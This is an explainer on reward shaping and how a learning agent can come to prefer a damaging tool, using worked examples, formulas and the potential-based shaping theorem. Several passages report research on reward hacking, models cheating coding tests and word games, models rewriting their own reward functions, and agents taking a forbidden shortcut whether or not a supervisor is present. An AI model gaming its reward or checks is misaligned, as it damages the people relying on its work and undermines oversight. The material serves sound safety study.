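# Reward shaping and harmful tool choice: why a learning agent can come to prefer an unsafe tool

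## Tools, policies and shaped rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. Designers often add further rewards and penalties to help the agent learn, which is called reward shaping. Many agents now also learn which tools to use. A tool is any external function, program or implement that an agent can choose to use as one of its actions, such as a search engine, a command that deletes files or a robot's floor sweeper. Shaping then affects which tool the agent comes to prefer as well as how fast it learns. The agent can come to prefer a damaging tool to a safe one if the damaging tool is faster, incurs smaller penalties or earns more bonuses, and nothing in the reward depends on the damage. Researchers have shown directly that shaping can produce wasteful or empty tool use,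 but they have much less evidence that it produces harmful tool choice.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. In a variant, the designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. A robot that is working properly will probably knock the vase over, even to save very little time, because no part of the reward depends on the vase. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but a robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and much else in an office, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption.

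That robot chooses only a route. The same problem becomes one of tool choice if the robot can use either a hand brush or a wide motorised sweeper, which clears the floor quickly but cannot steer round furniture.

### States, actions and returns

At any moment the robot is in some state, which takes in its position, the remaining dirt, its battery charge and the whereabouts of the vase. It takes an action, such as driving forward, sweeping with the brush or sweeping with the machine. The office passes into a new state and the robot receives a reward. One complete run, from dirty floor to clean floor or to the end of the allotted time, is an episode. The robot learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

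$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return if it arrives on the third step and 3.9 if it arrives on the tenth. A discount factor below 1 therefore favours quick tools even without a penalty for slowness.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The tool-selection policy is the part that gives the probability of choosing each tool in each situation. Training makes actions that have led to higher returns more probable. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, an agent that has learned well prefers the sweeper exactly when $Q(s, \text{sweeper}) > Q(s, \text{brush})$. The vase affects that inequality only if some reward depends on the vase.

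Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, apply the same vocabulary to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), the policy is the model itself and the episode is one full response. For models that work with tools over many turns, Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats the model's whole output in a turn as a single action. Unlike the robot's setup, nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to 1, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a single reward at the end counts the same however long the episode ran. Discounting then gives quick tools no advantage, and a preference for speed has to come from elsewhere, typically from a penalty the designer adds for time or length.

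### Why designers add to the reward

The base reward is the reward for the task itself, before any additions. It is often an outcome-only reward, such as 1 if the floor is clean at the end and 0 if not. Such a reward is easy to write but gives little information about which earlier actions helped. According to Zhang, episodes of tool-using language models last from 10 to more than 100 turns. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an episode of that length fails because of one bad tool call on turn 3, an outcome-only reward penalises the dozens of sound actions after it just as heavily. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

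*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how the problem can affect an agent's tool use. The training method under study samples a group of attempts at the same question, scores each by its final answer, and makes every token of an above-average attempt more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely. A tool call that ran correctly therefore becomes less likely when the attempt containing it ends in a wrong answer. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the net credit for tool calls is negative exactly when the wrong attempts contain more tool text per turn than the right ones, which can happen even if most attempts are right. Retries make this worse, because models tend to call a tool again after an error, and they retry more often in attempts that end in a wrong answer.

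When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in this way, net tool credit was negative in most batches. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference without tools, and the share of the model's calls that executed successfully also fell. The model got worse at using its tools but did nothing harmful. The result is still a good argument for giving an agent some feedback along the way. ToolRL, an earlier study of reward design for tool use, also supports this. According to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), it found that a reward for the final outcome alone carries too little signal for an agent to improve its tool choices.

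### The common shaping terms

A shaping term is a reward or penalty that the designer adds to the base reward to guide learning. The shaped reward, on which the agent actually trains, is the base reward plus all the shaping terms. For one step of an episode the sum looks something like this:

$$R_{\text{shaped}} = R_{\text{base}} + b_1 P + b_2 C + b_3 F - c_1 - c_2 K$$

$P$ is the progress made in the step. $C$ is 1 if the agent made a correct tool call, $F$ is 1 if its output has the required format, and $K$ is 1 if it called any tool at all; each is 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weights $b$ and $c$.

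- The progress bonus ($b_1 P$) pays for partial completion, such as each square metre of clean floor. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains language models on multi-step tool tasks, a coverage term pays for the required steps that the model completes.
- The bonus for a correct call ($b_2 C$) pays for the right tool at the right point. *PEARL* (2026) compares each step of a model's plan with a reference plan and pays for matching tools, so that a perfect plan earns 1. *Synthesize and Reward* gives partial credit as well: about 0.33 for the right tool with the wrong parameters, and about 0.66 for a well-formed call that fails to run.
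- The format reward ($b_3 F$) pays for output that other software can read, for instance a call with the correct field names.
- The step cost ($c_1$) charges for every unit of time, whatever the agent does with it.
- The call cost ($c_2 K$) charges for using tools. Some designers charge only above an allowance: the penalty in *Synthesize and Reward* is $-\alpha \max(0, n - B)/B$ for $n$ calls and a budget of $B$, and a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. *EnvFactory* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences of calls.

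Step costs and call costs are both efficiency penalties, and so are charges for the length of a text.

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) gives the complete reward calculation for a working product, an assistant for financial advisers. Format, correctness and efficiency add at most 1 each, and a breach of the compliance rules subtracts 10. An otherwise perfect answer that breaks a rule therefore scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −7, while any answer that breaks none scores at least 0. But the penalty applies only to breaches that an automatic checker detects. Liu describes one it missed, in which the assistant took a client's withdrawal of $500,000 as a sign that the client might be losing confidence in the market. The checker looked for things like guaranteed yields and stock recommendations, and the answer contained neither, so the breach went unpenalized, as in the vase problem.

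Designers have good reason to shape rewards. In *Synthesize and Reward*, removing either the adaptive call budget or the bonus for naming the right tool lowered the models' scores by about 9 points in aggregate across three benchmarks. But the coverage term on its own encourages indiscriminate tool calls, because each extra call raises the chance of matching a required step and carries no penalty. The call budget exists partly to offset this. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that every additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. Potential-based shaping, which rewards only the discounted change in a score for each state, is proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but simply adding up bonuses and penalties carries no such guarantee.

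### What makes a tool harmful

A tool is harmful if using it causes or risks damage that the designer would not accept for the benefit gained. Whether a tool is harmful therefore depends on the situation. The motorised sweeper is harmful in an office with a vase but suitable in an empty warehouse. Risk counts even when no damage follows. For example, Amodei and colleagues would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never uses the water there.

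A merely wasteful choice uses up time, money or supplies but does no other damage. Examples are brushing a floor that is already clean and tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns reward by making tool calls whose results it does not use. Wasteful behavior can also become harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a drone that collects its coverage reward by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. If the drone lands in time, it only needs recharging, but if it falls on someone, it could injure or kill them.

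A dangerous tool can also be the right choice. When a user asks an agent to delete a folder permanently, the irreversible command is the one the user wants. A robot that smashes a window to let people out of a burning room does damage that its designer would accept. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Counting every use of a powerful tool as a failure in an experiment therefore overstates the harm, and counting unnecessary calls does not measure harm.

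### The visible reward and the hidden performance function

Whether a tool counts as harmful depends on what the designer would accept, but the agent does not train on that. The true reward is what the designer wants, including avoiding harm, whether or not anyone measures it. A proxy reward is any measured reward that stands in for the true one. To study the gap between them, researchers have to write the true reward down.

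*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of artificial worlds, each at most ten cells by ten. Each world has a reward function $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which the agent never observes and which scores both how well it does the task and how safely it behaves. The paper calls a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

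One specification problem resembles the vase example. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per time step, which encourages it to finish sooner. A box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box somewhere it can never be retrieved from. On a longer route, the box remains retrievable. $R$ includes only the goal reward and the time penalty, so the short route earns more. $R^*$ also deducts 5 if the box is stuck against a wall, or 10 if it is stuck in a corner.

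$R^*$ measures task performance as well as safety. An agent that stands still for the full 100 steps damages nothing and scores −100, far below one that jams the box in a corner and reaches the goal. Leike and colleagues accepted this so that $R^*$ could serve as a ground truth with benefit and harm on one scale, which the definition of a harmful tool also requires. They concede that grading an agent on a function it cannot observe may look unfair, but reply that such situations are likely in real safety-critical work. A more serious problem is that each $R^*$ fits one small world. For an agent with access to a company's servers, $R^*$ exists only implicitly, in the behaviour that people there would want.

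Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran these worlds in text form with language models. In one world, a shortcut crosses a tile for which $R$ deducts 30 only when a supervisor is present, while $R^*$ deducts 30 every time. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on $R$ against 13.39 on $R^*$. The prompts did not describe the rewards or the safety rule, and this missing information may explain part of that gap. Stronger evidence comes from smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained directly on $R$. Training widened the gap between the two functions because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had discovered the safer one.

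### Failures that look alike

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while serving the true reward badly. Amodei and colleagues used the phrase more narrowly, for cases such as a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, and classed breaking the vase as a "negative side effect". The broader sense suits tools better, since an agent that picks the sweeper because it earns more proxy reward is exploiting an omission in that reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks of a flawed reward from hacks of a badly constrained environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy. The sweeper could count as either, since the designer failed both to penalize breakages and to lock the sweeper away.

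Several other failures can also lead the sweeper to break the vase. One is tampering with the reward signal, where the agent interferes with whatever computes its score. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that alters the sensor that counts its points. The sweeper's count of clean floor, by contrast, is accurate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable environments went on to rewrite their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so in under 1% of cases, and the artificial training conditions may never arise naturally, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour.

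An agent may also choose a damaging tool because someone has deceived it, for example with a false description of what the tool does. The agent would then choose wrongly even if its reward were flawless. Leike and colleagues therefore treat adversaries as a robustness problem. In one of their rooms, a foe predicts the agent's choice between two boxes and puts the prize in the one the agent is less likely to choose, while $R$ and $R^*$ stay identical.

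An agent can also act unsafely through simple incompetence. In a world with a lake of lava, Çağatan and Zhao saw GPT-5-mini step towards the lava after wrongly concluding that it was lined up with the gap. That move reduces both reward and safety, so it cannot be reward hacking. Incompetence can also look like good behaviour. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden function in a world that tests whether agents resist interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

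The outcome alone, then, does not identify the cause. In reward hacking, the training reward rises while performance on the real task does not improve, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the reward. This check requires access to the training run, which outsiders seldom have. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that a model learns in training from the exploitation of a flawed task description after deployment. A deployed agent that chooses a destructive command may be repeating a habit it learned from a shaping term or responding to a badly worded request. To attribute the choice to the shaping term, a researcher would have to retrain the agent without that term and see whether the choice changes.

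## How a reward can rank a harmful tool above a safe one

The argument that shaping can lead an agent to a harmful tool has four premises:

1. The shaped reward depends on speed, cost or visible progress.
2. The damage is missing from the reward, arrives too late to count for much, or carries too little weight.
3. The harmful tool is fast because of what makes it harmful, for instance because it skips checks or reaches further than the task requires.
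4. During training the agent tries the harmful tool, earns more with it and so chooses it more often.

If all four hold, the agent learns to prefer the harmful tool even though nobody rewarded harm. There are good objections to each, and how strong they are depends largely on the numbers.

### The brush and the sweeper in numbers

Suppose that the cleaning robot's hand brush and motorised sweeper each clear the floor in 95% of attempts. The brush takes six steps and the sweeper two. The sweeper also breaks something in 10% of uses, and each breakage does damage worth 5 units. The designer pays 1 for a clean floor and charges 0.05 per step, so the expected rewards are:

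$$Q(\text{brush}) = 0.95 - 6 \times 0.05 = 0.65$$

$$Q(\text{sweeper}) = 0.95 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.85$$

The sweeper's advantage of 0.20 comes entirely from the four steps it saves. It causes an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in damage per use, which reduces its value to 0.35. This value is correct if the step penalty reflects what the robot's time is worth. If the designer added the penalty only to speed up learning and the time is worth nothing, the true values are 0.95 for the brush and 0.45 for the sweeper, and the agent's choice is even worse.

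*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives figures with the same pattern for a version of the box-pushing world that Leike and colleagues designed. Pushing the box straight into a corner earns a visible reward of 45, but its true value is 35. Taking the detour earns 43, which is also its true value. An agent trained on the visible reward would gain 2 points by pushing the box into the corner, which does 10 points of damage.

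The comparison can be written for any two tools. Let $p$ be a tool's probability of success, $n$ its number of steps and $h$ its probability of causing damage, with subscripts $b$ for the brush and $s$ for the sweeper. The designer charges $c$ per step and subtracts a penalty $k$ for each breakage that someone or something detects, which happens for a fraction $d$ of breakages. The sweeper then earns more than the brush when

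$$(p_s - p_b) + c\,(n_b - n_s) > k\,d\,(h_s - h_b).$$

The left side is what the sweeper gains through success and speed, and the right side is the extra penalty it can expect. Preferring the sweeper is a mistake if, in addition,

$$(p_s - p_b) + v\,(n_b - n_s) < D\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $v$ is what a saved step is really worth and $D$ is the real size of the damage.

In the example, the first inequality reduces to 0.20 > 0.1$kd$. If the designer detects every breakage ($d$ = 1), the penalty $k$ must exceed 2 to reverse the choice. If the designer detects only half, it must exceed 4, and if one in ten, 20. A penalty equal to the real damage, 5, is enough only when the designer detects more than 40% of breakages. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an objective of the same form, which subtracts a weight times the action's harm rate from the outcome.

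### Rewards for speed and visible progress

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models built for agent work, describes a speed reward that rises as the time taken to finish a task falls relative to a reference time. This is meant to encourage the model to run tool calls in parallel when it can. The published formula adds terms for process, speed and task performance, but has no separate term for damage.

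Rewarding visible progress can also go wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a coding model earned points for actions such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. The points let training continue because they distinguished between attempts that had all failed the real task. But the model earned them whether or not its actions repaired anything, and the share of tests passed stayed at about 5%. The book attributes the failure to the choice of bonuses and defends reward shaping in general. The run wasted effort, but the book reports no damage.

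Discounting can favour the sweeper without any shaping term. Suppose the designer drops the step cost, sets the discount factor to 0.9 and gives the reward for a clean floor on the step after the tool finishes. The expected discounted reward is then 0.95 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.50, for the brush and 0.95 × 0.9², or about 0.77, for the sweeper. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that discounting breaks ties between equally successful policies in favour of the one that succeeds earlier, but that too low a discount factor can favour a shorter policy that succeeds less often. With a factor of 0.9, the sweeper would still have the higher expected reward if it cleared the floor only 63% of the time, whereas with 0.99 it would need to clear it about 92% of the time.

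A designer can remove the incentive to choose the sweeper by rewarding only the outcome and not discounting, which is common for language models. Both tools then yield 0.95, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The vase is still at risk, because the agent may keep using whichever tool it favoured before, and even a small efficiency penalty would break the tie in favour of the sweeper.

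### Damage that the reward leaves out

The reward in the example does not depend on breakages, as in the vase problem that Amodei and colleagues described. A run with the sweeper earns 0.90 if the floor ends up clean, whether or not it breaks a vase.

The designer also cannot discover the problem by studying the rewards. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. They proved that the complete training record, including every answer, reward and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether or not the accepted answers include errors. No monitor that relies on this record alone can tell the two cases apart. Their theorem concerns wrong answers, but it extends to breakages that do not affect the reward, so someone has to inspect the office to find them.

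Discovering damage late causes a similar problem, even when the penalty reflects the full harm. In the discounted version of the example, suppose every breakage carries a penalty of 5. If the penalty arrives together with the reward for the clean floor, the sweeper's value drops from 0.77 to about 0.36 and the agent prefers the brush. If it arrives on the 21st step, discounting shrinks it so much that the sweeper is still worth about 0.71. The penalty reverses the choice only if it arrives by the seventh step. Without discounting, a delay alone doesn't weaken the penalty, but a penalty that would arrive after the episode ends never counts.

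Harm often spoils the task too, which lowers even an outcome-only reward, but the drop can be too small to change which tool the agent prefers. A sweeper that knocks over a vase leaves water and broken china on the floor it was supposed to clean. If every breakage makes the attempt fail, the sweeper's success rate falls from 95% to 85.5% and its expected reward from 0.85 to 0.755, which is still higher than the brush's 0.65. Losing the reward for success works like a penalty of 0.95 per breakage, but the agent would prefer the brush only if the penalty were above 2. With a penalty of 0.95, breakages would have to ruin more than 21% of attempts before the agent preferred the brush.

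The reply is stronger when the damage destroys something the agent needs, such as the code it is supposed to repair, but it fails when the harm falls on someone else. For example, an agent told to free disk space can still complete the task by deleting a colleague's files.

### Why speed and danger may go together

A preference for speed leads to harm only if the faster tools tend to be the dangerous ones, as they plausibly do in some settings. Asking for confirmation, making a backup and steering round furniture all take time, so a tool that skips them is faster. A tool with wide access can also save the agent the work of finding out exactly which files or records it needs.

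Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) write in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that an agent choosing between tools with different degrees of authority may pick the one that seems "easier, more flexible, or more likely to succeed" even if a safer one would do. Their categories of risk include bypassing safety checks and affecting more users or systems than the task requires. Both could make a tool more convenient as well as more dangerous. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a delivery robot told to be as quick as possible, whose best behaviour under those instructions might include spilling coffee on the carpet or running over cats.

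But a tool can be faster for harmless reasons. It may run two searches at once, or it may be better engineered. If speed and danger are unrelated, a preference for speed will not systematically favour dangerous tools. Toy experiments cannot show how often speed and danger are linked, because their designers usually build in the link. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, one test world has a vase on the shortest path to the goal.

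Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) formalized this objection in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. In their model, a language model chooses among lines of text, each with a probability of being successful and of being safe. If success and safety are statistically independent, training for success leaves the rate of safe behaviour unchanged. Otherwise, the covariance between safety and a weight that grows with success limits the change. In the argument about tools, shaped reward takes the place of success and is not independent of safety, because the sweeper earns more by moving in a way that breaks things. Cho and colleagues also found that models trained on mathematics and code kept their safety on five benchmarks, but those benchmarks measured responses to harmful prompts, not choices between a safe tool and a damaging one.

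### From a small advantage to a near-certain choice

An advantage of 0.20 might seem too small to produce a firm habit. A common kind of policy, the softmax policy, shows why it can. The agent keeps an adjustable score for each tool, $\theta_s$ for the sweeper and $\theta_b$ for the brush, and chooses the sweeper with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_s}}{e^{\theta_s} + e^{\theta_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_s - \theta_b)}}.$$

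Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 2.2 in the sweeper's favour gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed the standard way of training such a policy. Each update raises the score of an action that earns more than the current average and lowers the score of one that earns less, in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. With two tools whose expected rewards differ by $\Delta$, the gap between their scores grows at each update by

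$$2\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Take $\Delta = 0.20$, an even chance at the start and $\eta = 0.4$, the rate that Mei and colleagues used in their proofs. The agent chooses the sweeper 90% of the time after about 80 updates and 99% after about 675. Progress slows because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the choice becomes more certain, but it never reverses. Mei and colleagues proved that, from an even start, the probability of the action with the highest reward rises at every update.

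Another method, natural policy gradient, does not slow down in this way. According to *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026), each update multiplies an action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds in favour of the sweeper therefore grow by a factor of $e^{\eta\Delta}$ with each update. With $\eta = 1$, the odds rise by about 22% per update, and an even chance of choosing the sweeper becomes 98% after 20 updates.

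A smaller advantage delays this result without changing it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rate or Fate* about training that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. The kind of answer with the higher average reward takes over, and the size of the difference affects only how fast. All these calculations use exact average rewards. Real training relies on samples, so luck can speed up the process, slow it down or temporarily reverse it.

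In group-based training, reducing the efficiency penalty may not slow the process. Many such methods subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. Suppose four attempts all succeed, two with each tool. The brush attempts earn 0.70 and the sweeper attempts earn 0.90, which become −1 and +1 after these two steps. If the designer cuts the step cost to a tenth, the rewards are 0.97 and 0.99, but they still become −1 and +1. With tools that succeed 95% of the time, 81% of groups of four contain no failures.

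Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed this effect in groups where every attempt had failed. Wang trained language models on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. The success rate ended at 1% or less even when Wang varied the weight of that reward tenfold. Removing the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of runs without the extra reward. The algebra is the same when every attempt succeeds, but Wang did not test that case. The models in these experiments also became useless rather than destructive.

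### Tools that the agent never tries

Training cannot reinforce a tool that the agent never uses. Rad and colleagues showed that behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. A softmax policy gives every tool a probability above zero, but it can be so small that the agent never tries the tool in practice. Even if the agent does try the tool, learning may be slow. With the standard update above, an agent that starts by choosing the sweeper 1% of the time needs more than 600 updates to reach an even chance of choosing it.

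Large-scale training weakens this objection. A tool with a 1% chance of being chosen on each attempt will appear at least once in 15% of groups of 16 attempts, and in 47% of groups of 64. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems whose tests the models could cheat. The runs averaged about 59,000 attempts each, enough for even a 1-in-10,000 choice to come up about six times. They found that a model that rarely cheated at first could discover an exploit and quickly come to rely on it. This happened sooner when models made more attempts per problem. The starting rate alone predicted the timing poorly, since some models that cheated more at first took longer to do so routinely.

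Something similar can happen without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover how to cheat, but after doing it once they almost always did it again. Cheating at a word game or a coding test does no damage in itself, so both studies are evidence about how models discover and repeat cheats rather than about harm.

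Earlier training may also have taught the agent to avoid dangerous tools, and many methods penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. Each action's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the action's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If the agent starts by choosing the sweeper 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the advantage of 0.20 raises that figure only to about 7%, so the agent still usually avoids the sweeper.

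It holds less well if developers periodically replace the starting point with the current policy. Five full rounds have the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to 0.02, and the agent then chooses the sweeper more than 99% of the time. Models can also lose learned caution in practice. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), training models to answer questions with a search tool gradually undid the safe search behaviour they had learned earlier.

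### Changing the example

The outcome depends on the numbers. Each variation below changes one feature of the original example, and the brush never causes damage in any of them.

| Change | Brush | Sweeper, as rewarded | Sweeper, damage counted | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Sweeper, wrongly |
| No step cost, and time is worth nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | No preference |
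| The sweeper succeeds only 70% of the time | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Brush, rightly |
| Breakages occur in only 2% of uses | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Sweeper, rightly |
| Each step really costs 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Sweeper, rightly |

If the sweeper succeeds less than 75% of the time, the reward ranks it below the safe tool, even though the reward ignores breakages, because the time saved is worth less than the lost successes. If the sweeper breaks something in fewer than 4% of uses, it is the better tool and no longer counts as harmful, since the designer would accept that much damage for the time saved.

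The last row describes an emergency in which debris blocks a hospital corridor and a patient has to get through. The penalty for each step of delay is three times as large as it would be in an office, while the sweeper is just as likely to break something. Saving four steps now avoids 0.60 in penalties, which is more than the expected damage of 0.50, so a robot that chooses the sweeper is doing what its designer would want. The sweeper is the better choice whenever the penalty per step is more than 0.125.

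If the designer set the breakage penalty at 10 as a precaution, the sweeper's expected reward would fall to −0.35 and the robot would wrongly pick up the brush while the patient waited. A penalty of 5, the real cost of a breakage, produces the right choice in both the office and the corridor, provided the designer detects every breakage and sets the step cost to what the time is worth in each place.

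## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The penalty for each step in the cleaning example changed which tool earned the most reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the added reward for moving between states equals the change in a score that the designer assigns to each state. They also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lack this form.

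### Bonuses that an agent can collect in a loop

The best-known failure of shaping appears in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it gained reward on part of each circle and lost none on the rest.

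Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, describes a soccer robot that received a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates", touching the ball continually without trying to score. Parr cites no original report, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a similar loop in a boat-racing game, where a bonus for hitting green blocks led the agent to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

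Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle problem. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, so a move forward now has a reward of +2 while a move back still has −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 each time, and without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than it could get from reaching the goal.

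Being closer to the goal is better, but the designer gave the agent a bonus for each move closer and didn't take it back when the agent retreated. Klassen instead gives the four positions on the way scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and uses the change in score as the bonus. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

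### The theorem and its proof

The score is called the potential, and $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping term is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent trains on the base reward plus $F$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the shaping terms add this to the return:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

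Most of the potential terms cancel when the discounted shaping rewards are added up. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it, and so on. After $T$ steps, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ are left. If the task never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds. If the task ends, the designer makes this term zero by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and their order stays the same.

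The same holds from any later state. The expected return after an action becomes

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a given state, so the sweeper's lead over the brush does not change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best under the shaped reward therefore also falls 0.02 short under the base reward. The proof also does not require good scores, so a designer who assigns them badly may slow the agent down but does not change which policy is best.

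Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping term must be potential-based to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, unless the designer knows more about the task. As Parr puts it, for every shaping term of another form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. A designer can also safely multiply the whole reward by a positive factor or add a constant to it, as in utility theory.

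An ordinary bonus can still be harmless in some tasks. If the brush already leads by 0.20, adding 0.01 for using it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task. But an agent's designer seldom knows enough about the task to check that a bonus is one of them.

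### A bonus for a tool result

Suppose an agent has to answer a question and can call a search tool first. The designer sets $\Phi$ to 0.1 while the agent holds the result it needs and to 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this has a quite different effect from a bonus of 0.1 for every call.

| Event | Potential-based term | Bonus for every call |
|---|---|---|
| First successful call | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 | 0.1 |
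| Each repeat of the call | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001 | 0.1 |
| Ending the episode | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 |

The agent loses 0.001 on any step it takes while holding the result, so the loss does not specifically penalize repetition. A repeat also delays the final deduction of 0.1 by one step, which gains the agent 0.001 and cancels the loss.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the agent already holds the result. If it answers at once, it gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it repeats the call and then answers, it gets −0.001 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89. One step of delay reduces the total by 0.01, the same as it would without shaping. With the bonus for every call instead, answering at once earns 1 and repeating the call first earns 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09. The same comparison holds after each repeat, so the agent does best by calling endlessly and never answering, which earns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

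Giving an ordinary bonus only for the first call stops the loop but still distorts the choice of tool. Suppose the agent answers correctly 95% of the time without searching, and searching does not improve on that. Answering directly is worth 0.95, and searching first is worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. A one-off bonus of 0.1 raises the value of searching first to 1.04. The potential-based term leaves it at 0.94, because it later subtracts the 0.1.

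Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, prove the corresponding result for software that controls a language-model agent by choosing when it should retrieve information, call a tool, check its work, revise or submit. They show that a bonus for the first action can change which policy is best, and they warn that rewarding checks or revisions may encourage unnecessary ones. They trained their own controller only on the quality of the finished task.

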